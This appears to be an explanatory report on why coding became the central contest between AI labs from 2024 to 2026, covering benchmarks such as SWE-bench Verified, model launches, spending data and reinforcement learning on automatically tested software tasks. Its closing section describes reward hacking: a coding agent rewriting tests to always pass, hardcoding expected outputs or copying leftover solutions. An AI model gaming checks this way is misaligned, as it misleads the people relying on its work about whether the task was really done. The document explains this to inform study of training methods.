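# Why coding became the leading axis of frontier model competition from 2024 to 2026

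## How coding became the main contest between AI labs

Between mid-2024 and the end of 2026, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems came to compete more over coding than over any other skill. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest, each built a product that carries out programming work from plain English requests with little supervision. Both published software engineering scores with most of their major releases, and businesses came to spend more on AI for coding than on any other kind of AI application. The clearest starting point for the change is 20 June 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

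### Models, agents and scaffolds

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing and from further training on particular tasks. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. The companies that train them, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are usually called labs.

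People use these models either through a lab's own app, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, or through another company's software, which calls the model through an API (application programming interface). Labs charge for API use by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic charged $3 per million tokens that the model read and $15 per million that it wrote. The API matters for coding because many programmers use AI inside a code editor made by another company, which pays a lab for every call.

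A model on its own only produces text. Repairing a program also requires opening files, changing them and running the result, so developers build a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, instructions and memory. A coding agent is a model running in a loop inside a scaffold. The scaffold sends the model a task and a list of tools, and the model replies with a request to use one, such as a command to run. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the model's next input. The loop continues until the model replies without requesting a tool.

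Small choices in a scaffold affect how well the agent works. In late 2024 Anthropic described a scaffold with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Its engineers noticed that the model sometimes gave the wrong file path after moving to another folder, so they made the editing tool accept only complete paths. They also made the tool replace text only if it occurred exactly once in the file. Otherwise the tool returned an error so the model could try again. A coding score therefore describes a model together with its scaffold, and the same model can score quite differently in a different one.

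### How one SWE-bench Verified problem works

For much of this period, the standard benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Users report faults there by writing an "issue", and programmers propose repairs by submitting a "pull request" containing the changed code. A pull request normally includes unit tests, which are short programs that check whether the code behaves as it should.

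Each problem starts from an issue that a human programmer has already resolved. The agent receives the text of the issue and a copy of the project from just before the fix, in a working Python environment, but not the human's fix or the tests that came with it. The agent can read the code, change it, and write and run its own tests. When it finishes, the evaluator runs the tests from the original pull request. The problem counts as solved only if every test that the fault had caused to fail now passes and every test that passed before still passes. The score is the share of the 500 problems solved, so each problem is worth 0.2 percentage points.

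In one successful run that Anthropic described, the model looked through the project's folders and wrote a short script that reproduced the error described in the issue. It then edited the source code, ran the script again to check the repair, and submitted the fix after 12 steps. Other runs took more than 100 steps and more than 100,000 tokens, and some hit the limit on how much text the model could take in. Because the grading tests are hidden from the model, a run could also appear to succeed and still fail. Some of these runs made a superficial patch when the code needed a deeper change. Others solved the problem in a way that the original tests did not accept, which is one reason to doubt that the score measures useful work exactly.

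SWE-bench Verified is called "Verified" because people checked its tasks. The original, larger SWE-bench included tasks that no one could solve from the issue alone, for example because the tests required an error message with a particular wording. Reviewers selected 500 solvable tasks, which OpenAI released in August 2024, two months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out. Anthropic therefore built its reputation in coding on a benchmark that a rival had helped create.

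### Three measures of "leading"

Calling coding the leading axis of competition means that labs used it more than any other skill to compare their models, sell them and set priorities. The evidence comes from what labs put first in launch announcements, where customers spend their money, and where labs direct their own effort, and it is uneven in each case.

Anthropic's launch announcements gave coding more prominence between 2024 and 2026. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, Anthropic first listed results for graduate-level science questions (GPQA), undergraduate knowledge (MMLU) and writing short Python functions (HumanEval). Remarks on humour and natural tone followed, and the result for coding agents came further down. Fifteen months later, Anthropic opened its announcement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by calling it "the best coding model in the world". Coding still came first in 2026. The launch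 text for Claude Fable 5, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5*, listed software engineering first among the model's strengths, and the results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* begins with two coding tests.

OpenAI fits this pattern less well. When it launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company's data showed particular strength in "knowledge work" such as law, accounting and finance, and mentioned coding and mathematics only afterward. OpenAI's launch text of September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists computer use (operating ordinary programs through the screen, as a person does) and browsing before software engineering. InfoQ, a news site for programmers, reversed the order in its headline, *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Astra for Coding and Computer Use* (2026). Two months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* opened with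 the heading "A new standard for professional work". OpenAI did put coding first for a separate line of models with "Codex" in their names. Judged by the order of strengths in announcements, then, coding led throughout Anthropic's range from 2025 but in only part of OpenAI's. Announcements are also advertising, so this order is better evidence of what a company expects to sell than of what it worked on hardest.

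A simpler explanation is how much companies spend on coding. In *2026* (2026), a report on business use of AI, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated that coding accounted for $34.0 billion, or 44%, of the $77.3 billion a year that companies were spending on AI applications by September 2026. Chatbots came second with $25.0 billion. Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic, and its report rests on a poll of nearly 400 decision-makers at US companies, according to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), an article in a Chinese business newspaper. The totals are therefore rough, but moderate errors would not close the gap between coding and most other categories.

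The labs' effort is the hardest of the three to observe, because outsiders do not see how a lab divides its staff and computing power. Their products offer indirect evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI built the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and both companies later used them as the base for other kinds of agents. Anthropic wrote that it had made Claude Code because the tool its own staff wanted did not exist, and in September 2025 it began offering the underlying software to customers to build agents for any purpose. A year later OpenAI updated the Codex "harness", another word for scaffold, to make its new model faster at operating a computer.

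### How much chatbot use is coding

Even so, most consumer conversations with chatbots are not about code. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study by Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues that OpenAI published with academic economists, found that 4.2% of messages from consumer accounts were about programming. Practical advice, looking things up and help with writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations.

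Coding was a much larger part of what Anthropic's customers did than of what the public did with ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot. In its Economic Index report of September 2025, a regular study of how people use its models, Anthropic classed 36% of conversations in the Claude app as computer and mathematical tasks, a category made up mostly of programming. For API traffic the figure was 44%. These figures are not strictly comparable with OpenAI's, because OpenAI counted messages, while Anthropic counted conversations or API exchanges matched to a list of occupational tasks. The OpenAI study also left out business accounts and the API, where programming is likely to be more common. Still, differences in counting are unlikely to explain a ninefold gap. All the figures predate the rapid growth of agents in 2026.

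A small share of conversations can also account for a large share of the work that models do. A question about a recipe may take a few hundred tokens, whereas a single SWE-bench problem can take more than 100,000. By September 2026, according to Menlo Ventures, agents accounted for 80% of all tokens on OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach hundreds of models. That figure includes agents used for tasks other than coding, and it overstates agents' share of AI use as a whole because OpenRouter's customers are developers. Still, agents' heavy token use helps explain how labs could earn so much from coding when most of their users never try it.

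### From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-6.2 Astra

These were the main releases, with the coding claim that each company made.

| Date | Model | Lab | Coding claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 64% on an internal test; its earlier Claude 3 Opus, 38% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Anthropic | 49% on SWE-bench Verified; previous best, 45% |
| December 2024 | o3 (announced, not yet on sale) | OpenAI | 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified |
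| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 62.3% on SWE-bench Verified |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | OpenAI | 56.4% on SWE-Bench Pro |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 65.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0; 57% on SWE-Bench Pro |
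| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | "Best model for software engineering to date" |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Better coding, at prices 20% below GPT-6 Astra's |

Anthropic's internal test at the launch of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resembled SWE-bench. The model received an open-source project and a plain-language description of a bug to fix or a feature to add. It solved 64% of the problems, against 38% for Claude 3 Opus, which was larger and cost five times as much. Nobody outside Anthropic could repeat the test or run a rival's model on it, and early reactions did not all single out code. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, thought the new model was probably the best available and pointed to its evaluation scores, speed and price in a note on launch day (Willison,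 2024). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches Claude 3.5 Sonnet to raise bar for model intelligence* (2024) mentioned coding along with image processing.

In October 2024 Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name, this time with a result on a public benchmark. The new model solved 49% of SWE-bench Verified, or about 245 problems, compared with 45%, or about 225, for the best earlier system. The lead was small, but Anthropic had used a short prompt and two general-purpose tools, while other teams had raised their scores by careful work on scaffolds. This suggested that the improvement came mainly from the model. Anthropic expected outside developers to push the score higher.

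On 29 October GitHub began offering the model in Copilot, its coding assistant, which had until then depended on OpenAI's models. Anthropic put GitHub's community at over 100 million developers in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GitHub Copilot* (2024), though that figure includes everyone on the site, not just those who chose Claude. Anyone already using Copilot could now compare the two labs' models on their own code by changing a setting.

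Meanwhile, OpenAI was developing its "o-series", models trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. OpenAI released a preview of the first model, o1, in September 2024 and presented it mainly as an advance in mathematics, science and competitive programming. In December 2024 it announced a successor, o3, with a score of 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, far above Anthropic's 49%, but customers could not use o3 until April 2025. For several months OpenAI had the highest announced score while many developers still preferred Claude, an early sign that a lab could lead on coding benchmarks without leading commercially.

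Anthropic released its next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. It could reason at length, as the o-series did, or answer at once. Its score of 62.3% was lower than the one OpenAI had announced for o3, but it was on sale the day it was announced. Anthropic also released a limited preview of its own coding agent, Claude Code, which runs in a programmer's terminal (the window for typing commands) and can edit and test a whole project. Until then, Anthropic had mostly supplied models to other companies' coding tools. OpenAI's Codex agent followed in May 2025, and by the end of the year OpenAI was reporting very rapid growth in its use, according to ITPro.

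Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2% in September 2025, and the method Anthropic published shows how much such a score depends on procedure. The figure was an average over ten trials, and the prompt told the model to use tools as much as possible, ideally more than 100 times, and to write tests before attempting a repair. The score rose to 82.0% when Anthropic used more computing power to make several attempts at each problem in parallel, discard any that broke the project's visible tests, and have a second model choose among the rest. With the same underlying model, this procedure solved about 24 more problems, a larger gain than Anthropic's celebrated 20-problem lead of October 2024.

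Claude Opus 4.5 followed in November, scoring 80.9%. Menlo Ventures considers this release, more than any earlier one, the point when models moved from answering questions to carrying out long tasks. It cites agent traffic on OpenRouter, which tripled in the week after the launch. The timing is striking, but a good deal of the traffic in the week after a much-publicised release comes from people trying the model out, and the firm has a stake in Anthropic's success.

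By then the benchmark was becoming less useful for telling the best models apart, and the labs were turning to others. A week after GPT-5.2, OpenAI released a version specialised for programming and published a score of 56.4% on a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.2-Codex advances software engineering with better reasoning and context understanding* (2025). SWE-Bench Pro includes problems in four programming languages instead of Python alone. The drop from about 80% to 56% reflects a harder test, not a weaker model, and scores from different benchmarks are not directly comparable.

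The rivalry was most visible on 5 February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex almost simultaneously. The AI Track's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.3-Codex and Frontier Orchestration Platform* described the timing as deliberate and wrote of "AI coding wars". Anthropic reported 65.4% for Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, and OpenAI reported 77.3% for GPT-5.3-Codex. SiliconANGLE (2026) correctly reported that GPT-5.3-Codex set records on both Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro, but the size of the advance depended heavily on the test. Compared with OpenAI's own model of seven weeks earlier, it gained 13 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and less than one point on SWE-Bench Pro.

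In April, Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to a more powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview. It released the successor in two forms later in the year. Approved users got Claude Mythos 5, and everyone else got Claude Fable 5, the same model with safeguards. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* named agentic coding and cybersecurity as the areas where Mythos 5 beat its rivals. OpenAI replied in September with GPT-6 Astra, which it called the best model for software engineering to date.

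An outside comparison did not support that. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability and publishes separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index by 166 points to 164 and set a record in mathematics. But Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167. Anthropic's own later results put GPT-6 Astra ahead on two newer tests. It led by 42.8% to 32.4% on FrontierCode 2.0, where the agent must produce changes to real projects that are good enough to merge, and by 65.5% to 56.3% on FrontierSWE v2. It seems that the two companies were close in the autumn of 2026 and that which one was ahead depended on the benchmark.

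Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. It scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 41.1%. Anthropic had based its claims on SWE-bench Verified for more than a year, but that benchmark no longer appears in the results table. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists coding first among the areas of improvement. Its first example of the model's work before release is a set of software migrations that Anthropic's engineers could not otherwise have completed.

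GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November at the same price as Fable 5.2, $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reported that OpenAI's coding claim this time was largely about cost, with the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol nearly matching Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 for about a fifth of the money. By OpenAI's own assessment, Astra was also its first publicly released model to reach the "High" level of ability to improve AI systems.

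Independent testers disagreed about which of the two models was better overall. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first of 74 models in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The research firm SemiAnalysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on its own benchmark, which has 206 tasks in fields from chip design to law, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) called it "bad at software engineering". Epoch AI had found a milder form of the same weakness in the previous Astra. In both cases an OpenAI model came first overall but fell short in software engineering, so the contest over coding was at least partly separate from the contest over general ability. Despite these rankings, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that when Epoch AI tried both models and four others on tasks from its own daily work, none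 met the standard it expects of its staff.

### Five explanations

People in and around the industry have offered five main explanations for why coding became so central to competition between AI labs. They are compatible, and the disagreement is mostly about how much weight each deserves.

- Programs can check other programs automatically, so labs could train models on coding at large scale without paying people to judge every answer.
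- Software developers and their employers were willing to pay more for AI, and sooner, than other customers were.
- Developers took up the new tools quickly, and their use gave the labs feedback and income with which to improve the next models.
- The labs wanted AI systems that could do AI research, and much of that research consists of writing and running code.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet happened to succeed with programmers, and other labs copied what had worked for Anthropic.

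## The case that automatic tests made coding cheap to train

A lab that trains a model by reinforcement learning has to separate good attempts from bad ones, often hundreds of thousands of times in a single run. Judging an essay or a business plan takes a person, or a second model that imitates a person's judgement, but a computer can run a program and check the result. People who favour this explanation argue that automatic checking let labs improve coding faster and more cheaply than most other skills, and that the labs then competed where they were making the most progress.

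### Tasks that are easier to check than to do

The AI researcher Jason Wei set out the general idea in an essay, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. Some tasks take much longer to do than to check. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works. Other tasks run the other way. Checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it, and finding out whether a new diet is healthy would take years. Wei's "verifier's law" is the claim that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He breaks "easy to verify" into five conditions:

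- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
- The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions to the same problem, not just accept or reject them.

Short programs meet the first three conditions well. Much of the technical criticism of this explanation concerns the last two conditions, which tests meet less well.

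Wei also points out that preparation can make a task easier to check. Reading someone else's code for mistakes is tedious, but once a good set of tests exists, anyone can quickly check any number of solutions. Programmers had been writing such tests for decades for their own purposes, and AI labs could use the many that were in public projects.

"Law" is a strong word for Wei's evidence, which is mainly that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that nearly all of those were easy to verify. Wei notes that a benchmark that was hard to verify would struggle to become popular, so there are few well-known cases that could have counted against him. Easy checking also can't fully explain the focus on coding, since sudoku solutions are easy to check and labs don't compete on them. Mathematics has checkable answers too. Coding stood out because it combined automatic checks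 with a huge stock of existing problems and customers who had a use for the result.

### One round of training on a software task

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an automatic check to determine which of a model's attempts to reinforce. One round of training on a software task goes roughly as follows.

1. Engineers set up a task in the same format as a SWE-bench Verified problem, without the human fix and its tests. They package the project, with everything it needs to run, in a container, an isolated and disposable computer system.
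2. The model makes several separate attempts at a repair, each in a fresh copy of the container. The attempts differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
3. When an attempt ends, the training software copies the hidden tests into the container and runs them. The attempt earns a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fail.
4. The training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the actions in successful attempts become more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.
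5. The updated model moves on to new tasks.

A benchmark in this format is therefore also a template for training environments, and a lab that can build one can build the other.

To decide how to adjust the weights, many researchers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains it as a comparison between several answers to the same question. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese lab DeepSeek described how it trained a reasoning model, gives this formula for the "advantage" of attempt *i*:

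**Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of all rewards in the group) ÷ (standard deviation of those rewards)**

Here rᵢ is the reward for that attempt, and the group is all the attempts at one task. Training makes everything the model did in the attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a model attempts a task eight times and passes twice. The mean reward is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation, which measures the spread of the rewards, is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each pass gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ −0.58. If only one attempt had passed, it would have got about +2.65. If seven had passed, each would have got about +0.38, and the single failure about −2.65. The formula gives an attempt more weight when its outcome is rarer for that task.

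If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

Every step in an attempt gets the same advantage. If an agent took 30 steps to reach a successful repair and ten were pointless, all 30 get +1.73. Training separates useful steps from useless ones only over many attempts, because useful steps appear more often in attempts that pass. GRPO also limits how much one update can change the model, so that a few lucky attempts do not distort it.

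An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), usually trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO instead uses the average reward across a group of attempts, which saves computing power but requires many attempts at each task. This suits software well because once the tests exist, marking another attempt takes very little extra work.

### From programming contests to real projects

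In the first detailed public accounts of this kind of training at scale, models trained on programming contest problems, which require short, self-contained programs and come with test cases.

For DeepSeek-R1, published in January 2025, the training software ran the model's contest programs against those test cases and compared its math answers with known results. The first-stage model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had no human-written solutions to imitate. It made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per training step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million graded attempts. During training, its answers grew longer and it checked its own work more often.

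A month later, OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reported how a series of the company's models did in simulated contests from Codeforces, a programming competition website that rates each competitor.

| System | Rating | Percentile among competitors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, not trained to reason at length | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1, trained further | 1673 | 89th |
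| o1-ioi: o1 with extra reinforcement learning on coding | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, choosing among many solutions by a hand-designed method | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, early version, without that method | 2724 | 99.8th |

OpenAI built o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. The model wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each problem, used a procedure designed by OpenAI's engineers to choose which 50 to submit, and scored 213 points. o3 later scored about 396 on the same problems with a much simpler selection rule, above the gold medal threshold of about 360. During training, o3 had developed its own checking method, in which it wrote a slow but obviously correct program and compared the output with that of its fast one.

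These results fit the explanation, but they do not show how much of the gain came from training on code. OpenAI gave o3 much more computing power than o1, and the version that took the olympiad test also had newer training data. The comparison that best isolates training on code is between o1 and o1-ioi without the selection method, because OpenAI built o1-ioi by adding reinforcement learning aimed at programming to o1. The rating rose by 134 points between those two models, compared with 1,051 points from o1 to o3.

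The gains also extended to ordinary software work. On SWE-bench Verified, o1-preview scored 8.1 percentage points higher than GPT-4o, o1 scored 8.6 points higher than o1-preview, and o3 scored 22.8 points higher than o1.

Training directly on real projects was harder because a project may need particular versions of dozens of other programs to run. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, classes tests as a check that takes few resources for short programs but many for repairs to whole projects.

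In February 2025, researchers at Meta trained a model without running any tests, citing the cost of running code and the shortage of working environments (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025, *SWE-RL*). They copied 4.6 million projects from GitHub and collected about 11 million usable pull requests, from which they selected fixes for reported bugs. Their training software scored each of the model's fixes from 0 to 1 by how similar its text was to the human fix, or −1 if it was in the wrong format.

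The resulting model, built on Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified. Wei and colleagues also ran a simpler test that gave each model the files that needed changing and one attempt. The original Llama solved 5.4%, a version trained to imitate worked examples solved 29.6%, and the version trained by reinforcement learning solved 34.8%, about five points more than imitation. Much of the improvement over the original came from learning to answer in the right format, which Llama had managed only 12.2% of the time.

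The method has a flaw, which the researchers acknowledged: a correct repair scores badly if it looks different from the human one. They also still needed tests for evaluation. The model reached 41.0% by writing 500 candidate repairs for each problem, and the scaffold ran tests to help choose one. In early 2025, researchers had millions of real problems available but could automatically check solutions to relatively few of them by running the code.

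All three papers appeared after the June 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they are better evidence of how labs kept improving at coding in 2025 and 2026 than of how Anthropic took the lead. Anthropic may well have trained that model on test results, since a system called CodeRL had used the method in 2022, but none of the three papers describes how Anthropic trained it.

### Mass-producing training environments

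By 2026 researchers had found several ways to build environments in bulk. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares eight earlier systems. Some follow SWE-bench in starting from issues or pull requests. R2E-Gym starts from recorded changes to a project and can write new tests for them. SWE-smith takes a working project and adds faults that make its existing tests fail. MindForge gives the model a program's documentation and a compiled copy, and has it write the program from scratch. All of these need something besides the code itself, such as a bug report, a set of tests or a written description, which many projects lack.

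CodeMidas, which researchers at the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi built with several universities, needs only the source code. An AI agent looks through a project for a feature whose effects are visible from outside, such as a command that prints a result. It deletes the feature's code and writes a description of what the feature should do. It then runs the original program on many inputs, records the results and turns them into tests. In one of these tasks, the model had to restore an option for skipping hidden files, and it checked its work on a file named ".secret.csv" with the option on and then off.

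Automatic construction produces many faulty tasks, so most of the remaining work is quality control:

- An agent reviews each test and removes demands that the description does not mention, such as the exact wording of an error message.
- The tests run in six fresh containers. They must fail both times with the feature missing and pass all four times with the original code restored.
- An agent tries to cheat by searching the container for leftover copies of the deleted code.
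- A coding agent attempts the task four times, and a reviewing agent looks for wrong solutions that passed and right ones that failed.
- A frontier model makes several attempts. The task stays only if some pass and some fail.

The last rule follows from the GRPO formula, under which a model learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails. The rule works only approximately because the model that screens the tasks is not the one being trained.

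This left 5,545 tasks from 3,185 projects in 23 programming languages. The original code for a typical task was 142 lines long. Ye and colleagues used the tasks to train Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 with GRPO, and the model made 32 attempts at each one. They left out the division by the standard deviation, so in the example above a pass would have counted +0.75 and a failure −0.25.

The model improved on all five outside benchmarks tested. Its score rose from 10.0% to 21.7% on DeepSWE, a set of software repair tasks, and from 63.7% to 72.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On ProgramBench, where a model has to build whole programs, the share of programs that passed at least 95% of their tests rose from 4.5% to 21.5%. Late in training, the model also read or searched the project about 40 times before its first edit, up from 27, and ran a wider variety of checks after its last edit.

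The same team also measured how the number and quality of tasks affected the results. The model scored 17.6% on DeepSWE after training on 1,000 filtered tasks, 19.1% with 3,000, and 21.7% with all 5,545. When the team trained it on about 8,000 tasks without cleaning and filtering them, it scored only 17.1%. These results come from one company's model, and the gap between 17.1% and 17.6% is too small to mean much on its own, but using eight times as many tasks brought no visible benefit without cleaning and filtering.

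### What a check costs

In Ye and colleagues' procedure, AI agents write each task, test it, attack it and attempt it repeatedly, so the main cost is computing power rather than programmers' time, though the paper does not give a price per environment. The cost is also one-off, because once an environment works, a lab can use it to mark as many attempts as it likes and reuse it for later models.

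The cost of marking is easier to estimate. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 64 tasks at a time, with eight attempts at each. The code ran in 512 containers on two ordinary servers. Generating the attempts and updating the model took 64 graphics processors (GPUs), the expensive chips on which AI models run. The training runs lasted six to eight days and covered 270 or 400 steps, which is about 138,000 or 205,000 attempts. Each attempt therefore took three to five minutes of GPU time. If a GPU costs $2 an hour, that is 10 to 20 cents per attempt, and the two servers that ran the code would have added little.

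If human reviewers had judged the attempts instead, earning $30 an hour and taking ten minutes per repair, each judgement would have cost $5, and reviewing 200,000 attempts would have cost $1 million. One training step of 512 attempts, which took the computers about half an hour, would have needed 85 hours of human work. The wage, the review time and the GPU price are my assumptions, but halving or doubling any of them would not change the conclusion.

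In practice, no lab would pay people to judge every attempt. The usual alternative is a reward model, a second AI system that learns from a limited set of ratings and then scores everything else. DeepSeek trained one for general helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers, using ratings from an earlier DeepSeek model rather than people. Tests therefore save much less money when compared with a reward model than when compared with human judges.

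The larger advantage of automatic tests is that they hold up better over long training. DeepSeek's researchers chose not to use reward models for mathematics and code because, in their experience, a model in large-scale training learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. In a later 1,700-step stage, they used preference scores only for the last 400 steps, because using them for longer seemed to cause the same problem. *DeepSeek-R1* therefore supports a slightly different version of the explanation, which is that labs could train on code for longer before the reward became meaningless.

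### When every attempt fails

A reward of 0 or 1 at the end of a long task carries very little information. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task and makes eight attempts, all eight will fail about 66% of the time, and the model will learn nothing from them. With 32 attempts, the chance that all of them fail falls to 19%, but the lab has to pay for four times as many.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a project that failed on this kind of task. The team trained a model with 14 billion parameters on about 280 problems from SWE-bench, with a single pass-or-fail reward at the end of each attempt. Wu and colleagues succeeded with a model of the same size and 4,578 tasks, about 16 times as many. The projects also differed in other ways, so the number of tasks may not explain the different results.

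One remedy is to add a reward model to the tests. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a model to read a complete attempt and estimate the probability that it had solved the problem, without running any code. They added this estimate to the test result, so a successful attempt scored between 1 and 2, and an attempt that finished but failed scored between 0 and 1. Failed attempts could therefore receive different rewards without outscoring a successful one.

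With tests alone, their coding model reached 51.8% on SWE-bench Verified. With tests and the reward model together, it reached 54.8%. The reward model alone produced faster progress at first but weaker results later. Shum and colleagues also compared two early reward models that were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts. Training with one went smoothly, but training with the other collapsed because its scores did not match the real chance of success. The method still depends on tests, because the researchers used test results to label the attempts from which SWE-RM learned.

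Wu and colleagues tried to avoid using a separate reward model. In their method, Behavioral Self-Rewarding, the model being trained is also used to judge which of two of its own failed attempts at a task made more progress, for example by looking in the right file or gathering useful evidence. When judging, it is given the human fix, which it does not have while attempting the task. The comparisons become a bonus or penalty of at most 0.15, so a passing attempt always scores well above a failing one. They also used a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, a step that would have magnified these small differences whenever every attempt in a group failed.

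After 400 training steps, the 14-billion-parameter model trained with the new method solved 34.7% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 32.1% when trained on tests alone. Training took about 20% longer, but the extra time does not seem to explain the gain, because the new method had already reached 33.2% after 270 steps. Random bonuses of the same size did not help, which suggests that the judgements contained real information. For a larger model, the improvement was only 1.1 points, less than the variation between repeated evaluations of the version trained on tests alone.

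Both methods therefore added about two or three points at best. They make training on tests somewhat more efficient, but most of the improvement still comes from the tests.

### Unreliable tests

A bad test can do more damage in training than in a benchmark, where it makes one score wrong. If a test accepts a faulty repair during training, the model becomes more likely to write similar ones, and if it rejects a good repair, the model becomes less likely to write repairs like it. In the example of eight attempts, a correct repair that wrongly failed the tests would receive −0.58.

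Such mistakes are common enough to matter. Shum and colleagues note that tests from real projects often require too specific a solution and are sometimes unrelated to the reported fault, and that few teams rigorously check model-written tests. *One to More, More to One* (2026), a paper on training software agents, cites recent audits that found unclear task descriptions, broken environments and incorrect repairs that passed the tests.

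The CodeMidas results are the best reply to this objection because they show that agents can find and remove enough faulty tasks to make a difference. They also show that the objection holds for unfiltered tasks. Reliable tests are cheap to run but cost money to produce, and a lab that can afford more quality control will get more from the same public code. Even a reliable test covers only what its author thought to check, which may not be everything a user wants.

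### Long attempts

Wei's second condition was that a check should take seconds. Tests often run that fast, but an agent's attempt at a real repair takes much longer. In Wu and colleagues' evaluations, the model trained on tests alone took about 19 minutes per attempt on average. CodeMidas allowed up to 500 turns and about 516,000 tokens per attempt, nearly 16 times the token limit at the start of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training.

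Some of the delay is avoidable. Wu and colleagues prepared the next batch of containers while the model was updating, and started each attempt as soon as its container was ready. Because more than 95% of successful attempts finished in under 40 steps, they also lowered the limit from 50 to 40. Training became faster and the results improved.

Long attempts are a problem in other fields too. An agent that prepares a legal brief or a market analysis also needs time to do the work, and then someone has to judge it. Coding loses much of its speed advantage on long tasks, but automatic tests can still check the result quickly and inexpensively.

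### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means satisfying the automatic check without doing the intended task. A coding agent might rewrite the tests so that they always pass, write a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers, or find a copy of the solution left on the machine. If the trick works, reinforcement learning makes it more likely, as it would any other success. When legitimate attempts rarely pass, a successful trick can receive a very large advantage, because the GRPO formula gives such advantages to unusual outcomes.

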